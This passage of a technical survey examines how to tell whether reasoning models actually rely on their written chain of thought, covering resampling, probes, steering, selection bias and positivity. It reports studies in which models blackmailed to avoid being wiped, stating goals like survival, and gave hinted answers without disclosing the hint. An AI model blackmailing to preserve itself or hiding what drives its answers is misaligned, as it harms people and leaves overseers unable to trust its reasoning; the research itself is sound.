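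Off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, while resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers also looked at the text immediately around each insertion. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model ignored the inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan, both in the blackmail scenario and on MATH problems.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | MATH: ignored | MATH: plan changed |
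|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less often, but changed its plan only slightly more often. On MATH, it ignored them more often than any other kind, although their average effect on a five-point scale was slightly larger. The advantage of on-policy text therefore seems to depend on the task.

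The difference in effect also can't come from who wrote the sentence, because an identical sentence in the same place would have the same effect whoever wrote it. The two methods must therefore be inserting different sentences. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", whereas a resampled one was "However, that's speculative", written in response to a particular scheme. The resampled sentence is more specific as well as more natural. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent use token probabilities to construct likely sentences, but these still had less effect than resampled ones, so high probability alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

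Another possible explanation is that models notice tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models. When warned that their reasoning might have been altered, the models detected changes only modestly more often than chance, and often not significantly so, even when half the reasoning was missing. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. They detected changes to their own reasoning no better than changes to another model's. A model might still react to an odd sentence without reporting it, but these results make deliberate resistance to edits less likely.

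If a handwritten edit has little effect, that is weak evidence that a model ignores its reasoning, but a large effect is harder to dismiss. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answers when names in its reasoning were swapped, so it was clearly using the text, even though it would not have written those names itself.

### When a deleted idea comes back

A model can restore an idea after someone removes it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps gave negative results and attributes this to redundancy.

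Macar and colleagues measure this tendency as resilience. They resample from the target sentence and look for the most similar sentence in the new text. If it is similar enough, they cut there and resample again. The number of rounds before the idea stops returning is its resilience. They then calculate a stricter form of importance, using only rollouts in which nothing similar to S ever appears:

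D( P(answer | no sentence from the cut onwards resembles S) ‖ P(answer | S) ).

They applied this to 20 blackmail traces from each of four models, with 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any sentence type, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their strict importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a rise in the blackmail rate from 50 to 53 per cent would give a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. Sentences that formed a plan had higher strict importance, although the ordinary measure had shown little difference between types.

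Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements were probably rationalisations, though they call this a null finding and don't treat it as definitive. The finding is about the statements and doesn't rule out a self-preservation motive. The prompt still includes the information that the model is about to be wiped, which could affect the decision whether or not the model writes about survival.

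The result for plans is less secure, because the strict measure selects rollouts by what happens after the cut. Rollouts that end in blackmail usually contain a plan for it, so keeping only those without a plan removes most of the blackmail, even if writing the plan down had no effect. The same selection could also make self-preservation statements look important if they tended to accompany blackmail. They still scored close to zero, which makes that finding more convincing.

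### Moving hinted reasoning to an unhinted prompt

Resampling can also show how a hint affects an answer when the reasoning never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They ran each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they chose one reasoning trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

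They then cut each trace after every sentence, placed the part before the cut under the same question without the hint, and had the model complete it 100 times. This resembles a natural indirect effect, because only the reasoning changes. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", a real but biased process rather than a false justification for an answer already chosen.

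The rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, and such traces will tend to move towards that answer under resampling even without a hint. A gradual rise isn't specific to hints either. Du and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, approached wrong answers gradually in 59 per cent of cases on ordinary mathematics problems. To isolate the hint's contribution, an investigator would need to compare these traces with unhinted ones that reached the same wrong answer. The bias does show in the wording, though, because "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint.

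Resampling the reasoning can have little effect on the answer when the hint stays in the prompt. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of responses had at least one step that clearly shifted the chance of the final answer by more than 10 points. With a hint, the model agreed with it 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of responses had such a step, because the answer was often almost certain from the start. These results don't contradict the transplant experiment, because in that experiment the hint could affect the answer only through the reasoning.

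### Cost, sampler settings and the choice of alternatives

Resampling a 100-sentence trace with 100 rollouts per sentence requires 10,000 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. It deletes one sentence at a time, measures how the probability of each later sentence changes, and fits a linear model to the results. The number of passes through the network grows in proportion to the number of sentences, and the method shows effects on intermediate steps as well as on the answer. But deletion is an off-policy edit, and the linear model assumes that effects are additive.

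Resampling can also measure how one reasoning step affects a later one, by comparing how often a sentence similar to the later step appears with and without the earlier step. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, Bogdan and colleagues found that a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely.

Using fewer rollouts saves money but adds noise. With 50 per step, as Du and colleagues used, the difference between two estimates near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points, so testing hundreds of steps separately would produce many false positives. Du and colleagues instead look for lasting jumps in the probability, treating it as constant between jumps so that neighbouring steps can share data. In their mathematics test sets, a model with its thinking mode off showed such jumps at only about 2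 per cent of steps.

For the job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, but resampled only once from each sentence and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. On one résumé, sentences noting that the question was whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. This design gives the average effect of a type of sentence, but reveals little about any one trace.

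All these effects depend on the sampler's settings. At temperature 0, resampling produces no alternatives to compare. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and Macar and colleagues used 0.7, both with top-p sampling at 0.95. A higher temperature would produce more unusual alternatives and could change a sentence's importance and resilience.

The similarity threshold is also a choice, and setting it at the median means that about half of all resampled sentences count as different, however much or little their meanings vary. A sentence that passes the filter may also differ from the original in several ways at once. The alternatives to converting 66666 to decimal include both other methods and vague remarks about thinking it over, so the measured effect depends on the mix of alternatives. But in arithmetic, the filter may treat 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 1 = 5 as having the same meaning, since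 they differ by only one character, and so discard the alternative most likely to change the total.

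## Shared causes of the reasoning and the answer, and selection effects

Resampling keeps the question and the earlier text fixed. Many studies of CoT instead pool runs from many questions, and often discard some of the runs. The reasoning (R) and the answer (A) can then agree because something else influences both, or because of which runs the researchers kept.

### The question as a common cause

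Long reasoning often ends in a wrong answer. The length itself may do harm, but hard questions also call for more writing and lead to more mistakes. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, dealt with this by having ten models answer each question 16 times. They used 300 problems from mathematics competitions and 198 science questions. For run j on question i, they subtracted the question's averages from the length L and from the correctness C, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

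L_ij − L̄_i and C_ij − C̄_i

They then correlated these two differences across all runs. A 900-word run counts as short on a question that usually takes 1,000 words. This controls for topic and difficulty, which are the same in all 16 runs of a question.

For most models, shorter runs were still more often right. The most consistent predictor of a right answer was the share of steps in branches that the model later abandoned. For all ten models, runs with a smaller share of these steps were more often right.

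Holding the question fixed doesn't remove causes that arise during a run. An early wrong turn could lead both to abandoned branches and to a wrong answer, much as the opening word did in the example with "Clearly" and "Hmm". Feng and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they picked the run with the smallest abandoned share from each set of 64, and accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. But picking a run doesn't change it, so this only confirms that the measure predicts accuracy. In the second, they deleted abandoned branches from runs that had gone wrong, and accuracy rose substantially. This is better evidence that the branches affect the answer, because deleting them changes the text.

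*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also treats the question as a confounder, but looks for correlations within groups of similar questions. This takes fewer runs per question, although differences between the questions in a group can still confound the result.

A correlation between groups can disappear within them. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) finds that CoT is more faithful in languages where models are less confident of their answers. The correlation between the language averages is −0.97, but within a single language it is −0.01. Low confidence in a particular answer therefore doesn't seem to make a model rely more on its reasoning. Something that varies between languages, perhaps how much the model knows in each, probably influences both confidence and faithfulness.

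Experiments can run into the same problem if they compare edits to different questions. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), errors carried through to the answer in 33.5 per cent of cases at early positions, 27.4 per cent in the middle and 22.5 per cent at late positions. Among cases with three or four steps left to write, the figures were 29.4, 23.1 and 30.6 per cent. The late cases in this group come from a different mix of tasks, including many where errors carry through more often. The experiment still measures the effect of each edit, but the differences between positions also reflect differences between tasks.

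### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

A model may settle on an answer internally and then write reasoning that leads to it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for this in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a statement about sport is plausible.

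The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged these separately for runs that ended in yes and runs that ended in no, and called the difference between the averages the direction w. Their probe, a simple classifier, scored 500 new questions by how closely the activations pointed along w. The AUC in the table is the chance that the probe scores a random yes run above a random no run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with misleading reasoning. Ranges show the lowest and highest values among the five models.

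| Task | Probe AUC | Average accuracy gain from CoT, in points | Changed with an ellipsis | Changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1.2 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | −0.2 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9.4 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 9.7 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where Cox and colleagues think the models work out the answer as they write. But reasoning helped almost as much on sports questions, and the probe did considerably better on them. Reasoning can also change an early commitment. The probe could predict answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning changed more than half of those answers in every model.

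By itself, a probe shows only that the activations contain information that predicts the answer. Before the model has written anything, its activations depend only on the prompt, so the probe is detecting differences between questions. If a sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, for example, a reader can predict what competent reasoning will conclude. A probe could therefore reach a high AUC even if the model derived its answer entirely from its written reasoning.

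Steering tests whether the direction has any influence. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations x at every token after the prompt,

x̃ = x + αw,

and compared the result with a push of the same size in a random direction at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers in every case. The random pushes also changed many answers, levelling off at around half, which is what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, which resisted random pushes better.

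This is good evidence that the direction can influence the answer, but it may do so by changing the written reasoning. In one example, steering led a model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then to answer accordingly. In other runs, the model wrote true premises but gave a conclusion that didn't follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues take such cases as a sign that a model can reach its answer without relying on the written reasoning. However, they kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final-answer phrase.

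Steering may also have changed answers partly by disrupting the model generally. In 108 of 200 sampled steered runs that ended in wrong answers, a judge model found both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The results also may not extend to models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there.

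A small study by Jo (2026), *Committed Before Reasoning*, suggests that models can overcome an early leaning. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to interpret Qwen3-8B's activations just before the recommendation. The second model answered "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking, but also in five of six that recommended driving. On unrelated prompts it answered "walk" only 17 per cent of the time.

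### Commitment partway through the reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B reasoned. They used a probe that could combine activations from all the tokens so far. They also interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. For comparison, another language model read the text up to the same point and reported which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

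On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, the probe and the forced answers were accurate well before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, the forced answers and the text monitor all improved more gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the text monitor gained accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it varied less between the two tests, from 0.435 on MMLU-Redux to 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

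Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it weren't. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90 per cent. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer based on an old version of the language, then switched when the text mentioned the difference between versions.

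The measure compares rates of improvement, so it would also be near zero if the probe stayed ahead of the text by a constant amount. The monitor only detects when the text discloses an answer, not when the text stops affecting the answer. Stopping the reasoning early tests the latter more directly. On MMLU-Redux, stopping once the probe was 95 per cent confident saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens, so not all of the reasoning was needed there either.

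Boppana and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 changed course or reconsidered about twice as often in runs where the probe wasn't confident throughout. They conclude that these moments reflect genuine uncertainty. But harder questions may both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more reconsideration, which could explain the pattern without any direct link between the two. Within runs, they found no consistent relation between the timing of these moments and shifts in the probe's confidence.

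Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, relied on forced answers to locate the moment of commitment. They cut the reasoning after each sentence i and recorded p_i, the model's confidence in its preferred answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase,

i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_(i−1).

In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which is evidence for a sharp transition. A largest increase alone would not be evidence, because every run has one. GPT-OSS 20B usually reached the boundary 43 to 68 per cent of the way through its reasoning, depending on the task, whereas Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23 per cent. Many later sentences contained checks of the answer or doubts about it but did not change it.

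The researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME problems, either before or after the boundary. When they altered a fifth of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs with changes before the boundary and 95 per cent with changes after it. When they altered half, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. The comparison is biased towards higher figures for the later changes, because these left the earlier reasoning intact in the model's context, whereas for the earlier changes the researchers removed everything that followed. Even so, altering half the later numbers changed 28 per cent of the answers, so text that the model no longer needs can still affect its answer.

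Scalena and colleagues also left out runs where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Commitment is likely to come earliest in those runs, so the boundary may come sooner when they are included.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern in nine models on seven tests. They estimated from the activations whether a model had settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The estimate and the text agreed at 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches they flagged, 58 per cent came after the internal estimate had stabilised. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

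A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may only be detecting the word it is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the upcoming candidate in 96.6 per cent of cases, while another identified the final answer in only 22.1 per cent, close to the 18.6 per cent expected from guessing. The pattern reversed in a separate test of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was much easier to detect, so the problem isn't universal.

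Han, Kim and Jeon also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The next name changed accordingly in 70 per cent of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent without the swap. The experiment was exploratory, but it shows why an effect on the next words isn't enough to show that a state fixes the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) recommends also checking whether the model would give the answer if asked, and whether it keeps that answer as it continues.

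### What a discovery algorithm would find

If a model commits to an answer before it writes anything, the answer depends only on the question. A discovery algorithm would then draw a direct arrow from Q to A. For a given question, the answer is the same in every run, so it shares no information with the reasoning and the algorithm leaves out R → A. This graph describes the reasoning that the model normally writes. The results on anachronisms show that the same model may still change its answer if someone gives it misleading reasoning.

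Runs of the same question can also commit at different points or to different answers. The sampled text must then have made the difference, because the text so far determines the activations. Suppose a model's first sentence gives the total of 625126 and 542611 as 1167737 in half its runs and as 1167757 in the rest. A later line repeats the first sentence's total 90 per cent of the time. The final answer matches the first sentence 95 per cent of the time, whatever the later line contains. The later line then agrees with the answer in

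0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86 per cent

of runs, although it has no effect. An algorithm that sees only the later line will draw an arrow from it to the answer. If it sees both, it can use the tenth of runs in which they disagree, where the answer nearly always follows the first sentence. If the later line always repeated the first, there would be no such runs, and the data couldn't show which of the two the model used.

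### Keeping only the correct answers

Researchers often test CoT faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how much this changes the result. In their notation, C is 1 if the original answer was right and 0 otherwise. A is 1 if the model responds correctly to an edit and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't stand for the answer.

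The average of A among correct runs is E[AC] / E[C], because AC is 1 only when both are 1. Subtracting the average over all runs gives

gap = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A]
= (E[AC] − E[A] E[C]) / E[C]
= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The last line uses the definition of covariance and that E[C] is the probability of a right answer. The formula requires no causal assumptions. Filtering doesn't change the score if A and C are uncorrelated, and it inflates the score if models respond better to edits on questions they got right.

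Pan and Pan tested this with arithmetic problems made of several linked operations. They changed one intermediate value and checked whether the model gave the new correct result. GLM-5.3 produced these counts:

| | Responded correctly to the edit | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The model responded correctly in 299 of the 515 runs with a right answer (58.1 per cent) and in 507 of all 1,000 runs (50.7 per cent), a gap of 7.4 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap: (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 = 0.074. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant by itself.

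The edit changed the problem, and the model solved the new version from scratch. A therefore measures whether the model can solve a second, closely related problem, and success on the second is very likely related to success on the first. The formula would still apply to studies that edit the model's own reasoning, but the gap could be larger or smaller.

Difficulty probably accounts for part of the gap. On problems with one editable operation, GLM-5.3 got 75 per cent of the original answers right and responded correctly to 92 per cent of the edits. With eight operations, it managed 36 and 42 per cent. Keeping only right answers therefore keeps more of the easy problems. If D is the number of operations, the covariance splits exactly into a part between problem sizes and a part within them:

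Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The first part accounts for 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8 per cent (uncertainty range 27 to 69 per cent). Pan and Pan present this as an association, because the number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty. With eleven operations, the model responded correctly to 55 per cent of edits, a higher share than with eight. The other 4.2 points remain unexplained.

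Filtering can also create a gap when all questions are equally difficult. Suppose a model uses its written reasoning on half of 100 questions and, independently, has a shortcut, such as a remembered answer, on half. Then 25 questions have both, 25 have only the reasoning, 25 have only the shortcut and 25 have neither. If the model answers correctly whenever it has at least one, it gets 75 questions right and uses its reasoning on 50 of them. Keeping only the correct answers therefore raises the apparent rate of reasoning use from 50 to 67 per cent.

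Among the right answers, the model used its reasoning on every question without a shortcut but on only half of those with one. Shortcuts and the use of reasoning were independent across all the questions, but among the right answers alone, shortcuts seem to make the model less likely to use its reasoning. Correctness here has two causes, and statisticians call such a variable a collider. Selecting on a collider creates a false dependence between its causes, as in the earlier example of deleted transcripts.

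Pan and Pan added a suggested answer to the problems and found no evidence in their main runs that the models copied it. However, 72 per cent of the suggestions were correct, and their check would have missed a model that silently copied a correct one. In a separate test, they told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on the suggestion. It followed a wrong suggestion in all 12 cases, once after working out the right value in its reasoning. A filter that kept only correct answers would have deleted all 12, although they are the clearest cases of a model answering against its own reasoning.

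### When adjustment is enough

Comparing several runs of the same prompt removes confounding by the question. Adjusting for the earlier text within a run usually also requires token probabilities or resampling.

An investigator can easily correct for selection by restoring the discarded runs, but may learn very little from the remaining data if those runs are gone. If Pan and Pan had kept only GLM-5.3's 515 correct runs and known that 485 were missing, they could have concluded only that the rate for all 1,000 was between 29.9 and 78.4 per cent. They tried giving more weight to correct runs on problems where right answers were rare, but this removed only 23 to 34 per cent of the gap. The weighting would remove the whole gap only if the number of operations accounted for everything that links a right answer to a correct response.

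When the prompt is fixed, a model's commitment to an answer before it reasons can't confound the relationship between its reasoning and its answer, but finding out when the model commits requires examining its activations or forcing it to answer early. To test whether its internal state affects the answer without going through the text, researchers have to change that state while keeping the text fixed.

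## When samples cannot separate reasoning that is used from reasoning that is not

Transcripts may not show whether a model used its reasoning, even if nothing confounds the reasoning and the answer and nobody has discarded any runs. They can show this only if the reasoning (R) sometimes differs from what we would predict from the question (Q), but capable models often write the same reasoning every time they answer a given question.

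### Two models with the same transcripts

Suppose a prompt says that a coin shows heads or tails, with equal probability. A model restates this as its reasoning, R, but gets it wrong with probability e, and then names a side as its answer, A. The R-reader copies its answer from R. The Q-reader goes back to the prompt and copies from Q:

R-reader: A = R
Q-reader: A = Q

If e is zero, half of each model's transcripts contain heads three times and the other half contain tails three times. The two models' transcripts have the same distribution, so no statistical test can separate the models, however many runs we collect. But we can separate them with a single edit to the reasoning. If the prompt contains "heads" and we write "tails" as the reasoning, the R-reader answers tails and the Q-reader answers heads.

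If e is above zero, the runs in which R differs from Q have the same effect as this edit. The conditional mutual information of R and A given Q is zero for the Q-reader, because Q already fixes A. For the R-reader, A repeats R, so it equals the uncertainty about R once we know Q:

I(R; A | Q) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e).

This is in bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The last column of the table gives the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ is at least 0.95.

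| e | R-reader, bits | Q-reader, bits | Runs for a 95% chance of one informative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0 | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

One informative case is enough only because each of these models always follows the same rule. A real model may use its reasoning in some runs and not in others. With e at 0.001, we expect three informative cases in 3,000 runs. A model that follows R only 37 per cent of the time would still follow it in all three about one time in twenty.

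When e is zero, A is independent of R given Q, and also independent of Q given R. An algorithm that treats every independence as a missing arrow will delete both arrows into A, so the answer appears to have no causes even though it always matches the prompt. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes this failure in the PC algorithm, a standard method based on independence tests. If X causes Y, Y causes Z and Y is an exact function of X, the algorithm removes both links to Z. Such a case violates the causal faithfulness assumption.

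Scoring the graphs with BIC doesn't help, because Q alone and R alone predict A equally well with the same number of parameters. The order of writing doesn't help either, because both possible arrows point from earlier text to later text. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews methods designed for such data. One of them looks for variables that are "information equivalent", meaning that each provides exactly the same information about a third variable. In the coin example, this method could detect that Q and R are interchangeable as predictors of A, but it couldn't determine which one the model uses.

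Interventions can distinguish causal graphs that observational samples cannot. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) presents ENCO, a method that combines observational and interventional data, and tests it on three variables where X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ and both cause X₃. ENCO recovered this graph without errors because X₂ no longer copies X₁ when an experimenter sets it at random. On ten larger graphs made up mostly of deterministic variables, ENCO averaged 1.4 mistakes per graph. SDI, another method that uses interventions, averaged 20.6, so interventional data doesn't guarantee an accurate graph.

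### Positivity in principle and in a sample

The coin with e = 0 violates positivity, because one value of R never occurs after a given prompt. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that most causal effects cannot be identified without some positivity condition, but that it can be weaker than textbooks often assume. It is enough for each value of the cause to be possible in each context. The R-reader with e = 0.1 never writes heads and then answers tails, so some combinations of Q, R and A never occur. We can still identify the effect of R, because both values of R occur after each prompt.

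Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish between an action that is impossible for some people in a population and one that is possible but absent from a sample. In their example, all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics took an action. Such people may always take it, or one in a hundred may not, in which case a sample of 15 would miss the exceptions 86 per cent of the time. The data look the same either way, so the investigator needs outside knowledge to tell which is true. A larger sample or a correct statistical model can make up for missing cases that are only rare, but if they are impossible, the investigator has to narrow the population, ask a different question or rely on assumptions to extrapolate.

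With a language model, we can look up the probability of the missing case. The network gives every token a nonzero probability, but the sampler can reduce some of these probabilities to zero. Suppose the network gives the right digit a probability of 90 per cent and a wrong one 10 per cent, so the odds are 9 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.6, they become about 39 to 1, which gives the right digit a probability of 97.5 per cent. Top-p sampling at 0.95 then keeps only the right digit, because its probability alone exceeds the threshold.

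Bogdan and colleagues used exactly these settings in their resampling experiments. With these settings, on-policy resampling at that point would never produce the wrong digit, even though the network assigns it a probability of one in ten. To get the wrong digit, an investigator would have to loosen the settings, which changes the system under study, or insert the digit by hand.

In practice, a model's next token is often almost fully determined by the preceding text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions while Qwen3-8B worked on AIME problems. At a temperature of 1, the entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64 per cent of positions. At such a position, the model departs from its most likely token less than once in 750 draws. Only a fifth of positions had an entropy above 0.672 nats, slightly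 less than that of a coin flip. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three distilled models. The most predictable 60 per cent of those tokens contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

Samples also tend to vary outside the calculations, which makes it hard to test whether a calculation affects the answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that parts of mathematical expressions were among the most predictable tokens, while the least predictable included "wait", "however" and "suppose". Two long runs on the same question will almost always differ somewhere, but both may still contain the step 2 + 1 = 3.

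Some of the variation concerns wording alone. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate it from variation in content. At each position, the model in effect chooses whether to write a connective or formatting token, which one to write, and what content to write otherwise. If s is the probability of a connective or formatting token, the entropy splits exactly into

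H = H(connective or content) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content).

In models trained heavily on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model, choices about connectives and formatting accounted for 26 to 41 per cent of the most uncertain fifth of positions. High entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that the log contains the alternative an investigator needs. Connectives and formatting can still affect the content, though. In one distilled model, the connective and the next content token shared 0.81 nats of information, so a "wait" may well lead to a calculation that the model would not otherwise have written.

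### When the cause is a property of the text

Positivity can also fail because of the variables an investigator holds fixed. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Topic and writing level may influence both the tone and the reply, and since nobody knows in advance which features matter, adjusting for the whole text seems safest. But the whole text determines the tone:

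P(polite | whole text) = 0 or 1.

No text is both polite and rude, so there is nothing left to compare.

Gui and Veitch avoid this by keeping only the information that helps predict the reply. For each email, a network predicts the reply once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and the method adjusts for these two numbers instead of the text. This works only if the tone remains uncertain once we know both numbers.

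Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, face the same problem in estimating how a military background affects voters' ratings of political candidates. A language model writes the biographies, so they can use the model's internal representation of each one, but they can't adjust for the full representation because it determines the text and therefore whether the candidate served. They train a network to extract the features that predict the ratings, and only then estimate the probability of a military background given those features. Estimates close to 0 or 1 are a warning that positivity has failed. Their method also requires that someone could change the military background without changing the other features that matter to voters.

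Positivity is hard to satisfy with text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that steering a model towards one concept will probably change related features too. Ignoring those features may confound the comparison, but adjusting for the full text violates positivity. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) notes that when several features are studied at once, every combination of them must have some chance of occurring. This gets harder as features are added, because ten yes-or-no features already have 1,024 combinations.

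Testing whether a correct tens digit matters is easier in one respect. The investigator can hold all the text before the digit fixed and doesn't need to learn which features of it to keep. Either a correct or an incorrect digit can still follow, if the sampler allows both. Comparing the two cases then measures the digit's total effect.

None of these techniques works in the coin example with e = 0, because the prompt is the common cause and completely determines the reasoning. Adjusting for the prompt removes all variation in R, but without that adjustment the confounding remains.

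### Steps that matter only together

Even when the reasoning varies freely, an investigator who examines one step at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a prompt asks a model to write two random bits, R₁ and R₂, and then to say whether they differ. The answer is their parity, or exclusive or (xor):

A = R₁ xor R₂,

which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. If the bits are independent and fair, neither predicts A alone, as in the earlier example of two coin flips. Screening each step for a correlation with the answer would therefore discard both, although together they determine it.

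Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, analyse a version in which random noise sometimes flips the answer. They replace the causal faithfulness assumption with a weaker one, which requires only that a link be detectable when we test a variable against up to two others at once. Testing A against R₁ and R₂ together reveals the dependence. In general, the test can't show which of the three variables is the effect, because each bit is also the parity of the other two. In a transcript, we can tell that A is the effect because it is written last.

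The number of joint tests grows quickly with the size of the groups tested. A transcript of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing only the pairs would miss an answer that depends on the parity of three steps, because it looks unrelated to any two of them. BIC can find a pair of bits that jointly predict the answer if the investigator scores whole sets of parents. A search that adds one parent at a time will stop without adding either bit, because neither improves the prediction alone.

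Experiments can miss a parity effect too. If we change R₁ and let the model write a new random R₂, the answer is still 1 half the time, so the total effect of R₁ on the answer's probability is zero. Resampling from R₂ onward does reveal an effect of R₂, because R₁ stays fixed. Someone who resampled at each step would conclude that only the later bit mattered. To detect the effect of R₁, we have to change it and keep R₂ fixed.

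### Steps that can replace each other

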